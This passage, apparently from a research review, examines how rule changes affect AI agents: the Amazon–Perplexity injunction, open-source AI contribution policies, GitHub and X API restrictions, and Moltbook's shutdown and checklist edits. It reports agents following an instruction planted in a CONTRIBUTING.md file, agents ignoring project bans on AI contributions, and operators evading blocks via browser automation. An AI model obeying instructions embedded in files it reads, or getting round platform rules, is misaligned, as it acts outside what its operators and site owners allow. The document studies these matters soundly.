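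The seller policy changed little for shoppers' agents, so their activity could help show what else was happening on Amazon in March. However, they do very different work from sellers' agents, and the court order against Perplexity came only five days after the policy took effect. Leaving Perplexity's agent out would reduce the order's effect on the comparison, but developers of similar agents may also have reacted to the order.

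### The injunction against Perplexity

Perplexity is an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes a shopping agent called the Assistant. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that when a user asks the Assistant to buy something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers return instructions for navigating the site, and the user's computer carries them out. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

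Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use Amazon's store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Comet Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

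On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The order was due to take effect on 17 March, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals "temporarily stayed" it on 16 March, in a filing quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported the next day that the order would remain on hold during the appeal. The appeals court vacated it on 4 August, so it never restricted the Assistant in practice.

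The injunction against the agent never took effect, but some summaries can give the impression that it did. Cooley writes that it "had barred" the agent from Amazon, and the entry for 9 March in PPC Land's timeline is that a court "blocks" it. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, write more precisely that the injunction "would have temporarily barred" the agent. A researcher who compiled rule changes from news summaries could wrongly record a ban of nearly five months.

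#### What an undelivered ban can show

In an ordinary study of an announced rule that reaches only some of its targets, a researcher can sometimes estimate the effect of enforcement by dividing:

effect of enforcement = effect of the announcement ÷ share of agents on which the rule was enforced because of it

Suppose an announced ban lowers agents' orders by 6 per cent on average and the platform enforces it on 30 per cent of the agents (both figures are invented). The estimated effect on those agents is a drop of 6 ÷ 0.3, or 20 per cent. The calculation assumes that the announcement affects orders only by leading to enforcement. In Perplexity's case, the enforced share is zero, so the division is undefined, and data on the Assistant's orders cannot show what this injunction would have done if it had taken effect.

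The case could still show how people responded to an expected ban. From 9 to 16 March, Perplexity and its users had reason to think that the Assistant would soon lose access to Amazon. Some users might have bought early or tried another agent. A researcher could compare the Assistant's orders on Amazon with its orders at other shops that week. But one week of data on one product would provide little evidence, and any response would reflect both Perplexity's decisions and its users' decisions.

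A researcher planning to study another ban could also test the method on the injunction, by running the analysis as if the injunction had begun on 17 March. A large estimated "effect" would have to come from something other than enforcement, such as publicity, changes that Amazon or Perplexity made for other reasons, or a poor comparison group. The researcher could then look for the same problem in the main study.

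Perplexity is better placed than Amazon to supply the data. The Assistant's requests come from the user's own computer without a label, so Amazon may struggle to distinguish them from requests the user makes by hand, but Perplexity's servers receive the screenshots and send the instructions. If the order to destroy data had taken effect, it might have removed part of the baseline as well as changing the outcome. A researcher studying a similar case should try to agree early with the company on which aggregate counts it can lawfully keep.

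The court case also suggests an outcome to measure besides the number of orders. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not select the best price or product for a user, but the appeals court considered Amazon's evidence weak and abstract. A study could compare the total price each user paid, including delivery, with the cheapest equivalent offer available at the time.

### The appeal ruling as a change in legal risk

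The 4 August decision could itself serve as a rule change, although it did not restore access that the Assistant had lost. The appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win under the anti-hacking laws because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. This lowered the legal risk for companies whose agents work similarly. Cooley warns that the risk remains higher for agents that don't rely on the user's computer to relay their communications.

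A researcher could use that distinction to compare agents that work through the user's browser with agents that run on their developer's servers, counting the online shops where each kind completes purchases. If the ruling mattered, the count should grow faster for agents that use the browser. Developers might redesign server-based agents to work through the browser, so the researcher should classify each agent by the design it had before 4 August.

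The ruling largely satisfies two of the checks, because its date is public and a court's schedule has little to do with how many orders agents placed the week before. After the stay in March, observers could guess the result but could not know it. The ruling's narrow scope is a bigger problem. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges' statement that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The judges also wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with the article, Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims against Perplexity's users instead. Developers may therefore have seen less risk for themselves and more for their customers.

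PPC Land reports that on 14 August, ten days after the ruling, Amazon's new Conditions of Use began sending most disputes with customers to individual arbitration, a private process outside the courts. The changes Amazon announced did not include its requirements for shoppers' agents. A study of purchases on Amazon could measure the ruling alone for only ten days, too short a time for most developers to redesign an agent. Purchases at other US shops would be a better outcome to measure, because the ruling matters there too and Amazon's new conditions don't apply.

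### Fees for agents' purchases

A marketplace or payment company could charge for agents' purchases instead of restricting them. As with Canada's message fee, researchers could measure exposure by the size of the charge. Suppose a marketplace added 30 cents to every order an agent placed. This would raise the cost of a $5 order by 6 per cent and of a $100 order by 0.3 per cent. The fee would barely affect operators whose agents had mostly placed large orders, so those operators could serve as a comparison group.

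Agents could reduce the cost by combining purchases. An agent that used to place five $5 orders might place one $25 order instead, cutting its number of orders by 80 per cent without changing what it spent. A study of a fee would therefore need to record the value and contents of orders as well as their number.

### Scores for the four candidates

Morton, Steiner, McCarthy and Cooley describe the rules and rulings in detail, but none estimates an effect on agents' activity. eBay plans to measure its results, so it may have internal figures.

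The table scores each candidate on the seven checks. The seller policy scores zero on recording if the outcome is the number of labelled agents, but could score higher if the outcome were price changes. If eBay cooperates, its ban is the best candidate for measuring how explicit wording affects agents' purchases. The August ruling is better for a researcher who can observe many agents across shops other than Amazon. The injunction is useful only for studying anticipation or testing a method.

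| Check | eBay's ban | Amazon's seller policy | Perplexity injunction | August ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known date | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Separate cause | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Came alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reached only some | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Enforced | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Same recording | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Enough activity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

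## Contribution rules in open-source software

Open-source projects leave a better public record of their rule changes than online marketplaces do. They keep most of their rules in text files next to the code, and Git, which tracks changes to those files, stores each change as a dated commit. Anyone can see who opened a pull request, when, and whether the project merged it. Projects also adopt similar rules at different times, so researchers can compare projects that have a rule with projects that adopt one later. The main weakness is that projects choose their own rules, often in response to the submissions that a researcher wants to count, as with the cap on open pull requests.

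### What AI contribution policies contain

An AI contribution policy sets out whether and how contributors may use generative AI. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) looked for such policies in the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub and added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel. They found 281 policies and classified them by hand. When two of the researchers independently classified the same 30 policies, they agreed on 162 of 180 decisions.

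Of the 281 policies, 83.3 per cent permit or encourage AI in code contributions, 14.9 per cent forbid it, and the rest give no guidance on code. Two-thirds of the policies require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the work, and almost half require contributors to disclose their use of AI. Policies are stricter about comments, discussions and reviews, where 27.8 per cent forbid AI, twice the share that permit it. In a project that allows AI-written code but not AI-written comments, an agent can prepare a pull request, but its operator has to answer the reviewers.

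The policies also list 188 countermeasures against "AI slop", a common name for low-quality AI-generated submissions.

| Countermeasure | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request with little or no review | 91 | rqlite may close it without comment |
| Ban or block the user | 39 | Oxc bans people who repeatedly submit slop |
| Disallow autonomous agents | 26 | Zed accepts nothing from them |
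| Restrict new or external users | 9 | Mypy closes newcomers' mostly generated submissions |
| Require approval before submission | 6 | Docusaurus wants significant changes agreed in an issue first |
| Add instructions for agents | 4 | llama.cpp tells fully autonomous agents to stop |
| Label the pull request | 4 | Vitest marks it "maybe automated" |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | Kilo Code asks for no more than three at a time |
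| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 | PocketBase takes them only from existing collaborators |
| Denounce the user | 3 | Ghostty keeps a public list |

These counts cover stated policies, not how often projects enforce them. For research on agents, the 26 policies that disallow autonomous agents may matter more than the 42 that forbid AI-written code. Some projects, including the Python library Requests, let a person use AI but prohibit unsupervised agents.

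To see how policies change, Hora and colleagues also tracked 92 files that contain only an AI policy, drawn from the 10,000 most popular repositories. Projects created 8 of these files in 2025 and 84 in 2026, and had already revised about half of them. Of the files' 196 commits, 104 are revisions. Maintainers clearly explained the change in 31 commit messages. They most often wanted better quality controls (8 commits) or clearer disclosure rules (7), and three commits restricted AI use further. At least one project, NetBox, instead removed its ban on AI-generated pull requests and added guidance for agents.

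The corpus does not show that projects in general are becoming more permissive. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) earlier found that 78 per cent of 118 policies allowed AI, but it covered fewer projects than the corpus and contrasted "allowed" with "discouraged", a broader category than "forbidden". Studying rule changes requires following the same project over time.

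### Turning policies into a table of treatments

The treatment here, meaning the thing whose effect the researcher wants to estimate, is a change in a project's rules, so each row of the table should describe one dated change rather than one policy. The project in the example below is invented.

| Date in force (invented) | Change | Where | Restriction | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | Contributors must disclose AI use | CONTRIBUTING.md | 1 | 0 |
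| 3 March 2026 | No autonomous agents; maintainers will close their submissions | CONTRIBUTING.md | 2 | 1 |
| 20 April 2026 | Same rule, copied to a file that agents load | AGENTS.md | 2 | 1 |
| 8 June 2026 | Only collaborators can open pull requests | Repository setting | 2 | 3 |

The restriction score is 0 for no rule, 1 for conditions on AI use, 2 for a ban on autonomous agents and 3 for a ban on AI-written code. The enforcement score is 0 if no enforcement is stated, 1 if maintainers close submissions, 2 if they ban accounts and 3 if the platform refuses the submission. Two scores are better than one because a strict rule can have weak enforcement. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about a single scale. It scores six organisations' policies on disclosure, responsibility, human oversight, licensing, enforcement and maintainer workload, but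 concludes that licensing-focused and oversight-focused policies address different problems, so neither is simply a weaker version of the other.

Researchers need to date each change carefully. Hora and colleagues link each policy in a repository to the exact version they read in August 2026, which preserves the wording but does not show when the rule began. The date a project created its AI policy file can also be too late, because one of the commits they list only moved an existing policy into such a file. Researchers should search earlier versions of all the project's rule files for the sentence that states the rule, then look for earlier public discussion that could have served as an announcement. The search has to be broad because an audit of 50 repositories by Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, found uneven and scattered guidance on AI.

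The table can then supply the rule that applied to each pull request when its author opened it. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* coded pull requests this way, but its data end in July 2025. Only 7 of 316 repositories had an agent policy in force when an agentic pull request arrived, too few to test whether policies made a difference. A new study would need pull requests from 2026, when most of the dedicated policy files appeared.

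Some projects will have no usable baseline. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found 19 repositories with guidance on AI agents, and in 15 of them the guidance predated the first AI-assisted pull request. A before-and-after comparison of agentic pull requests in those 15 would start from zero, whether or not the guidance had any effect.

### Written norms and the agents that read them

A written norm states what the project wants from contributors but does not enforce it. Whether the norm affects an agent directly depends on where the project puts it. A coding agent runs inside a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and files. Many harnesses automatically load an instruction file such as AGENTS.md into the model's input. Adding a rule to that file is like adding a line to the operator's instructions, so it is a treatment of the agent itself. But an agent sees a rule in CONTRIBUTING.md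 only if it opens the file, and it may not be able to access a rule on the project's website.

In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested how often agents find and follow such rules. They gave four agents 106 issues (bug reports or change requests) from 49 repositories, along with the code and the rule files, and checked whether each agent followed one particular rule. When the harness did not load that rule automatically, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5 per cent).

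Reading a ban also had little effect. None of the agents declined to contribute to projects that ban AI contributions. When the researchers copied the ban into the file that the agents load automatically, three agents still never declined, and the fourth, Codex running GPT-5.5, declined in 3 of 30 runs. Copying a disclosure rule into that file had more effect on three of the four agents. Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, for example, disclosed its involvement in 77 per cent of runs, up from 37 per cent. Copying a rule requiring agents to run certain checks made almost no difference. The samples are small, and Yang and colleagues note that zero refusals in 30 runs is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 11.6 per cent. Newer models may also behave differently.

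If deployed agents behaved like these, a study of a written ban in CONTRIBUTING.md would probably detect no effect unless operators read the ban themselves. If 3.5 per cent of agents opened the file and a tenth of those withdrew, submissions would fall by 0.35 per cent, which is far too little to detect.

Some deployed agents read much more. Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* (2026) describes an experiment by the maintainer of awesome-mcp-servers, a popular list of tools for AI systems. The maintainer added a line to CONTRIBUTING.md offering automated agents faster merging if they put three robot emojis in their pull request titles. In the next 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests had the emojis. There was no comparison group, but contributors had little other reason to add them, so the line almost certainly caused the change. The maintainer estimated that another eight pull requests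 came from bots, in which case about 72 per cent of the bots followed the instruction.

The difference between 3.5 and 72 per cent probably has several causes. Many of the agents on awesome-mcp-servers were assigned to get a project onto popular lists, so reading the submission instructions was part of their task, whereas Yang and colleagues' agents had a bug to fix. Adding the emojis was also easy and promised a benefit, while obeying a ban means giving up the task. Researchers therefore can't assume that a result about one kind of rule or task applies to another. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) tested ordinary contribution rules, such as those on code conventions and documentation, and found that giving agents the rules in advance raised compliance by only 8.75 per cent on average.

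Agent harnesses differ in which instruction files they load automatically. To reach every agent, Yang and colleagues had to put their text in AGENTS.md and import it through a second file, CLAUDE.md. If a project adds a rule to only one such file, a researcher could compare how submissions to that project change among agents that receive the rule automatically and agents that do not. Operators in both groups could read the rule, so the difference would mainly reflect whether the agent had it in its input. This design would need projects with many agents of both kinds. Such projects may be rare, since Hora and colleagues found contribution policies in the agent instruction files of only 34 repositories.

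### Enforcement by maintainers

Maintainers can enforce a rule by closing pull requests or banning accounts. This treatment mainly reaches operators, who learn that their agents' work is no longer welcome and can redirect or stop the agents. Its strength depends on the reviewer. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience and found that they looked for evidence of testing, a limited scope and a person who would take responsibility, and did not reject pull requests simply because AI had written them.

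A researcher can measure enforcement by the share of outsiders' pull requests that the project closes without review. A rise in that share comes from the project applying its rule, so it does not measure how agents respond. The number of new submissions is a better measure of the response, especially the number from operators whose earlier pull requests the project closed.

Review practices were also changing across projects generally. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 34 per cent of repositories with agentic pull requests merged all of them without review in May 2025, but 13 per cent did so in February 2026. A project that adopted a policy between those dates might have become stricter about review even without the policy.

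Enforcement in one project can also affect others. Ghostty, a terminal program, blocks people on its denouncement list and invites other projects to consult the list. If they do, an operator banned by Ghostty may also lose access to projects that a researcher chose for comparison.

### GitHub's technical blocks

A technical block stops a submission whether or not the agent has read any rule. GitHub introduced two such settings on 13 February 2026. The first lets a project disable pull requests entirely, but it also hides existing ones, so a researcher needs a copy made beforehand as a baseline. The second lets only collaborators (users with write access) open new pull requests. This setting is much easier to study because existing pull requests stay visible.

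On 29 June 2026, GitHub added a similar restriction for issues. It applies wherever someone without write access could create an issue, including through Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant.

A block is harder to date than a written norm because it is a repository setting, not a file, and Git does not record when a project switched it on. The researcher should ask the maintainers or look for an announcement, not infer the date from the last outsider's pull request. GitHub already offered temporary limits on activity by certain users before it added the new settings, so a project that never used the new settings may still have blocked newcomers for part of the baseline.

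People can still propose code changes when a project blocks pull requests. PocketBase, for example, suggests that they open an issue or discussion with a link to their own copy of the code. A study of displacement should therefore count issues that link to a proposed change. The June restriction closes the issue route, so researchers could study two treatments in sequence in a project that blocked pull requests in spring and issues in summer.

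| | Written norm | Enforcement by maintainers | Technical block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who responds first | The agent, if its harness loads the rule; otherwise an operator who reads it | The operator, after a rejection or ban | Any agent or operator that tries to submit |
| Source of the date | The commit that added the rule | The first closures or bans under the rule | The maintainers or an announcement |
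| Change that occurs even if agents do not adapt | None | More rejections | Fewer pull requests from outsiders |
| Most useful question | Do agents read and follow rules? | Do operators learn from rejection? | Where does the work go instead? |

### Exposure and adoption by choice

A restriction on outsiders may affect only a small share of the agents working on a project. In the repositories that *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* examined, owners and members launched 43.8 per cent of agentic pull requests, collaborators and past contributors launched 32.1 per cent, and people with no formal association launched only 3.7 per cent. The data did not show who launched the remaining fifth. A restriction to collaborators could have blocked between about 4 and 56 per cent of agentic pull requests, depending on who launched that fifth and how many past contributors had write access. *On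 Autopilot?* found that 67.5 per cent of the users who started AI-assisted pull requests had no prior ownership of the project's code. Both findings can hold if many outsiders submit once or twice while a few insiders submit often.

The researcher should therefore count outsiders' and insiders' agentic pull requests separately. Insiders work in the same project and the block does not apply to them, but they may still be a poor comparison group, since a project may close to outsiders because its insiders are using agents more. Robles and German argue in *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) that maintainers can now often direct an agent to make a change with less effort than it takes to review someone else's. Their examples include OpenAI's Codex, which accepts outside code by invitation only, and Ladybird, a web browser whose maintainers use coding agents extensively. If insiders'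 pull requests rise for this reason just as the block begins, difference-in-differences will overstate how much the block reduced outsiders' submissions.

The reason for a closure may also be unclear. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that Ladybird's policy does not show that AI was the only cause. Researchers should record each project's stated reasons without assuming they are complete.

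Submissions have grown a lot, which can hide a rule's effect. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) estimated that 294 repositories together received about 520 more pull requests a week after adopting AI than they would have otherwise, or roughly 1.8 per repository. At that rate, if a policy prevented one pull request a week at a repository, the total there would still have risen.

Researchers can partly address this by comparing adopters with projects that adopt the same rule later. For example, if projects adopt a rule in March, June and September, researchers can compare the March adopters' change up to May with the other two groups' change over the same months. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) used this approach to study maintainers who began using an AI code reviewer, and found a substantial rise in human-initiated pull requests in the first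 month. Later adopters probably resemble earlier ones more than projects that never adopt do. But the comparison still fails if each project adopts the rule in response to its own surge in contributions, because the later adopters have not yet had their surges.

Organisation-wide policies are more promising. One commit in Hora and colleagues' list links a repository to a policy that covers its whole organisation. If a surge in one large repository led to such a policy, the organisation's smaller repositories received the same rule without experiencing the surge. The treated group could consist of those smaller repositories and should exclude the one that prompted the policy.

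### Billing and package registries

Changes in the price of coding agents could avoid the problem of projects choosing their own rules. GitHub's move from charging for Copilot mainly by the seat towards charging for use is one candidate. It should affect operators whose agents run long sessions more than those who mostly ask for short completions. The operator would be the unit of study, and the researcher would measure each operator's exposure by its use before the announcement. Operators might switch to another company's agent, so the researcher would need to count submissions from every agent, not only Copilot.

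A package registry, from which developers download software libraries, could offer a different test. If it tightened its terms for automated publishing, agents could still write code but would have more trouble releasing it. Researchers would measure new releases rather than pull requests, and could use libraries that people publish by hand as a comparison.

### Estimates of the policies' effects

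No published study appears to estimate whether AI contribution policies reduce the number of agentic pull requests. The closest work is a 2026 study of 385 policies by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich. According to Rahman and colleagues, it found that projects with explicit policies had more disclosure of AI use, richer discussion during review and differences in code quality. The greater disclosure may only mean that contributors labelled more of their work. Hora and colleagues discuss the same study but still leave to future work whether contributors and maintainers follow the policies, and whether the countermeasures reduce low-quality contributions without driving away legitimate contributors.

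## API terms and the rules of agent-only platforms

An application programming interface (API) is a set of commands that lets one program use another company's service. Its terms set what each command costs, how often a program can send it, what the program may use it for, and how the program proves whose account it is using (authentication). An API term can stop an agent that has never read it, because the platform refuses the command, as with GitHub's blocks on pull requests. Compliance may be nearly automatic, so a researcher can learn more from what agents do instead than from whether they comply.

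### Automated replies on X

On 23 February 2026, the social network X began refusing replies sent through its API unless the original poster had mentioned the replying account or quoted one of its posts. The rule applies to X's self-serve tiers, which developers can sign up for without negotiating a contract, but not to Enterprise customers. *変更履歴*, the Japanese edition of X's changelog, records this and several related changes.

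| In force | Change | Exposed | Not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | No likes or follows through the API | Free tier | Basic, Pro and Enterprise |
| 6 February 2026 | New plan that charges for each use | Developers who join it | Subscribers who stay on Basic or Pro |
| 23 February 2026 | No uninvited replies | All self-serve tiers | Enterprise |
| 20 April 2026 | New prices; no likes, follows or quote posts | All self-serve tiers | Enterprise, for the removed actions |

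X announced the reply limit on the day it took effect, so operators had little time to react beforehand. X enforces the limit technically. The error message it returns is quoted in *Why can't I choose my X account to leave a comment from*, a help page from Ordinal, whose software posts comments for its customers. The reason for the rule makes it less suitable as a natural experiment. X acted because spam was already widespread, according to Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* (2026). If spam was at a temporary peak that February, some of the later fall would be regression to the mean.

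The limit came 17 days after the new payment plan and 52 days before X announced the April changes, so a study of replies can use those two periods as its baseline and follow-up. The study should not run past 4 May, when X moved its search tool to a new index and keyword searches stopped returning reposts. Counts from those searches could fall on that date even if no account changed its behaviour.

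A researcher could use public posts to measure an automated account's exposure to the rule change, as the share of its replies before 23 February that nobody had invited. Ordinal's page also lists an exception for replies to an account's own posts, so the researcher should exclude those from the count. A customer-service bot that answers only when mentioned would have a share near zero and could serve as a comparison. Comparing accounts by tier would be harder, because outsiders can't see which tier an account uses, and Enterprise customers would be a poor comparison for small developers.

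The rule will almost certainly reduce uninvited replies through the API, so it is more useful to study where the activity goes. Agents can write more original posts or use an ordinary web browser. X's developer rules prohibit browser automation, but an operator who was already sending spam may ignore them. Agents could also mention one another in their posts so that the mentioned agents are allowed to reply, although X restricted automated mentions on the same day. PiunikaWeb's *X API blocks automated spam replies* (2026) describes automated replies appearing seconds after popular posts. A researcher could therefore measure the network outcome without identifying any agents, by counting the replies that popular posts receive in their first ten seconds.

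X's April prices would allow a different study. A post sent through the API now costs $0.015, or $0.20 if it contains a link, so 100 posts a day would cost an operator $20 with links and $1.50 without. Researchers could measure each operator's exposure as the share of its posts that contained links before 16 April, when X announced the prices. If agents move their links into images or profiles, a count of links would overstate the fall in promotion.

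These are possible designs, not completed studies. Another would use likes and follows, which X removed from the Free tier eight months before removing them from the paid self-serve tiers. Paid users could serve as a comparison for Free users for the first 24 weeks, until the new payment plan began, but only X knows who was on which tier and who upgraded to keep liking and following.

### Terms set by model developers

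The company that supplies an agent's model can also change its terms. Suppose it sells a flat monthly subscription, then stops letting subscribers use it to run other companies' agent software. Operators who relied on the subscription for this would have to pay for each use and would face a higher price, while operators who already paid for each use would not. Both groups could keep the same model, so they would make a good comparison if the researcher could tell them apart.

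Platforms may not have a record of which language model each agent uses. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Without Function* that only 1.5 per cent of agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, name a language model in their profile.

### The Moltbook shutdown

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site where only AI agents are supposed to post. Agents connect through OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent at set intervals, called heartbeats, to check the site. An operator can also tell an agent to post at any time. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used a shutdown of the site to test a method for distinguishing agents that posted on schedule from agents that people had prompted.

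The method uses the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the time gaps between an agent's posts, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. Li classed agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Only 9,838 of 55,932 agents had the five posts needed for classification. Li classed 15.3 per cent of these as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

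Moltbook went offline after security researchers found its database open to anyone. By the time it returned on 3 February, it had reset every agent's authentication token, the credential that lets an agent post, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li argued that agents under close human control would return first. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This result is the main support for the method, because Li found no association between an agent's timing and either the content of its posts or the characteristics of its owner's account.

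#### The outage and the CoV

Any agent that posted both before and after the outage has at least one long gap in its record. Suppose an agent posts every four hours except during a 44-hour outage, so its gaps are 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 44 hours. The mean is 10.7 hours, the standard deviation is 14.9 and the CoV is 1.4. Li's method would classify this agent as human-influenced, although it never missed a scheduled post while the site was up.

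A longer record does not solve the problem. With *n* regular gaps and one gap that is *k* times as long,

CoV = (*k* − 1)√*n* ÷ (*n* + *k*)

For an agent that posts every four hours, *k* is 11, and the CoV is above 1 for any *n* from 2 to 76. Li's data cover 14 days, enough for only about 73 four-hour gaps outside the outage, so the agent would count as human-influenced however long it stayed on the site.

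Li removed gaps of less than one second, to exclude duplicate submissions, but does not describe removing the gap that the outage caused. If that gap remained, the test is partly circular. Even if every agent on Moltbook followed a perfect four-hour schedule, the method would classify agents that posted on both sides of the outage as irregular. If these made up 85 per cent of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the outage, but only 40 per cent of all classified agents (both figures are invented), the test would show a large difference without any human prompting.

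The same gap may explain a contradiction in the paper. Li also reports that scheduled agents resumed posting before human operators returned, based on a rise in the autonomous share from 9.2 per cent between 30 January and 2 February to 47.9 per cent between 3 and 6 February. This reverses the order in the other result, yet Li counts both as support for the method. A calculation that starts after the restart leaves out the outage, so the same agent can look regular over the few days after the restart and irregular over two weeks.

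Li also does not say which agents the 36.9 per cent describes. Among all classified agents, 54.8 per cent had irregular timing, so the 36.9 per cent can't be that share. It may be left over from an earlier version of the paper that covered ten days. If 54.8 per cent is the right comparison, the difference falls from 51 percentage points to 33.

Even the length of the outage is uncertain. Li dates it from about 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours. Another passage says Moltbook went offline on 1 February, which would fit an outage of 44 hours. But Li's data include 101 comments by four accounts on 2 February, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February. A researcher reusing the data should first look for hours in which nobody posted.

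A better test would classify agents only from posts made before the outage, as Malinova and colleagues classified traders from their behaviour before Canada's message fee. It would also record how long each agent took to return and which agents never did. Of the 629 agents that Li classed as autonomous in the early data, 474 posted nothing in the later period, so a comparison limited to returning agents leaves out most of them. Li has published the code and derived data but notes that errors may remain because the study took less than three weeks.

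#### Other causes of irregular timing

Moltbook also changed its check-in schedule during Li's study. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the interval set for agents dropped from a few hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that followed the schedule and posted at every check-in, with 12 four-hour gaps and then 240 half-hour gaps, would have a CoV of about 1.1 even without an outage.

*Autoreflection* (2026) accepts regular timing as strong evidence of automation but lists further reasons why an automated agent might post irregularly. The agent may respond to a mention, retry after hitting a rate limit, choose not to post or stop because its operator's laptop shut down. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the 100 busiest agents that were still active near the end of their study and found irregular timing in 99, including one that performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds,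 which is too fast for a person to do by hand. But they counted comments as well as posts, so their results don't directly test Li's measure.

Later papers use the timing data more cautiously. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) adds a second method based on features such as overnight posting and long inactive periods, and concludes that posting on Moltbook is mostly automated. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, treats regular timing only as consistent with automation. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) argues that no method, whether or not it uses timing, can tell if an individual post was autonomous or directed by a person.

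#### The four-account comment farm

Li's most striking before-and-after result is that four accounts' share of all comments fell from 32.1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Together the accounts made 131,399 comments, often within seconds of one another. Li attributes the fall to an intervention by the platform but does not identify one.

The token reset can't be the reason, because the accounts made 99.8 per cent of their datable comments on 5 February, two days after the site came back. After a one-day burst, their share of comments would be much smaller in the following days whether or not Moltbook acted.

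Li also changed how comments were collected after 5 February, from trying to include every comment to prioritising posts with at least 20 comments. The later sample may have missed the posts that the four accounts had mostly targeted, which were new and had few upvotes. Li collected the full text of only 11.6 per cent of the 3.86 million comments made during the study. The fall may be real, but the change in collection alone makes 0.5 per cent an unreliable estimate.

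### Changes to Moltbook's instructions

At each check-in, called a heartbeat, an agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it. Moltbook can change what thousands of agents read at their next check-in by editing that one file. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the checklist and two other instruction files to find six changes between January and March 2026. They compared activity in the seven days before each change with activity in the seven days after it, or the four days after it for the last change.

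| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Check in every 30 minutes, not every few hours | Share of posts with a comment fell from 90.1 to 32.0 per cent |
| 8 February | Caps during an agent's first 24 hours | New agents' first-day actions fell by 88 per cent |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the general forum | Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83 per cent |
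| 25 February | A puzzle before each post is visible; looser rules on following | Posts rose by 160 per cent |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with advice against posting for its own sake | Posts fell by 48 per cent |

This work is closer than Li's to a study of platform rules. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints change agents' behaviour while soft guidance does not. But they have no comparison group, and judging by their own figures, some of the effects are probably much smaller than the table implies.

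After the ban on cryptocurrency promotion, such posts fell by 83 per cent, from 24,055 a day to 4,167, but their share of the forum fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent. All other posts therefore fell by 79 per cent, from about 35,300 a day to 7,500. If cryptocurrency posts would have fallen by the same percentage without the ban, the ban reduced them by only about 18 per cent. A fall was likely anyway, because the week before the ban included a surge on 11 and 12 February, when agents created up to 148,897 posts a day. The ban is also an odd example of a hard constraint, because it was a sentence in a file that agents read.

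The caps allowed new agents 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. New agents' average number of first-day posts barely changed, from 3.78 to 3.57, and stayed above the limit of 3. If their remaining actions were comments, the number of comments fell from about 29 per agent to 0.4, far below the cap. Comments were also collapsing across the whole site that week, to fewer than 10,000 a day at one point. The caps did not apply to agents more than a day old, so a researcher could use the change in those agents' comments to estimate how much of the fall would have happened without the caps.

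Moltbook seems not to have enforced the first limit, at least against the accounts it should have affected most. At 100 comments a day, Li's four accounts could have made 400 comments between them on 5 February, but they made more than 118,000. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that a later influx of agents hid the limit's effect, but a lack of enforcement is a simpler explanation.

Archived files also give less precise dates than a changelog. The first archived copy of the March checklist dates from 5 March, although the study puts the change at about 1 March. The days between the last copy of the old file and the first copy of the new one are uncertain, so a researcher should leave them out of both the before and after periods.

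### The AITRAP arena

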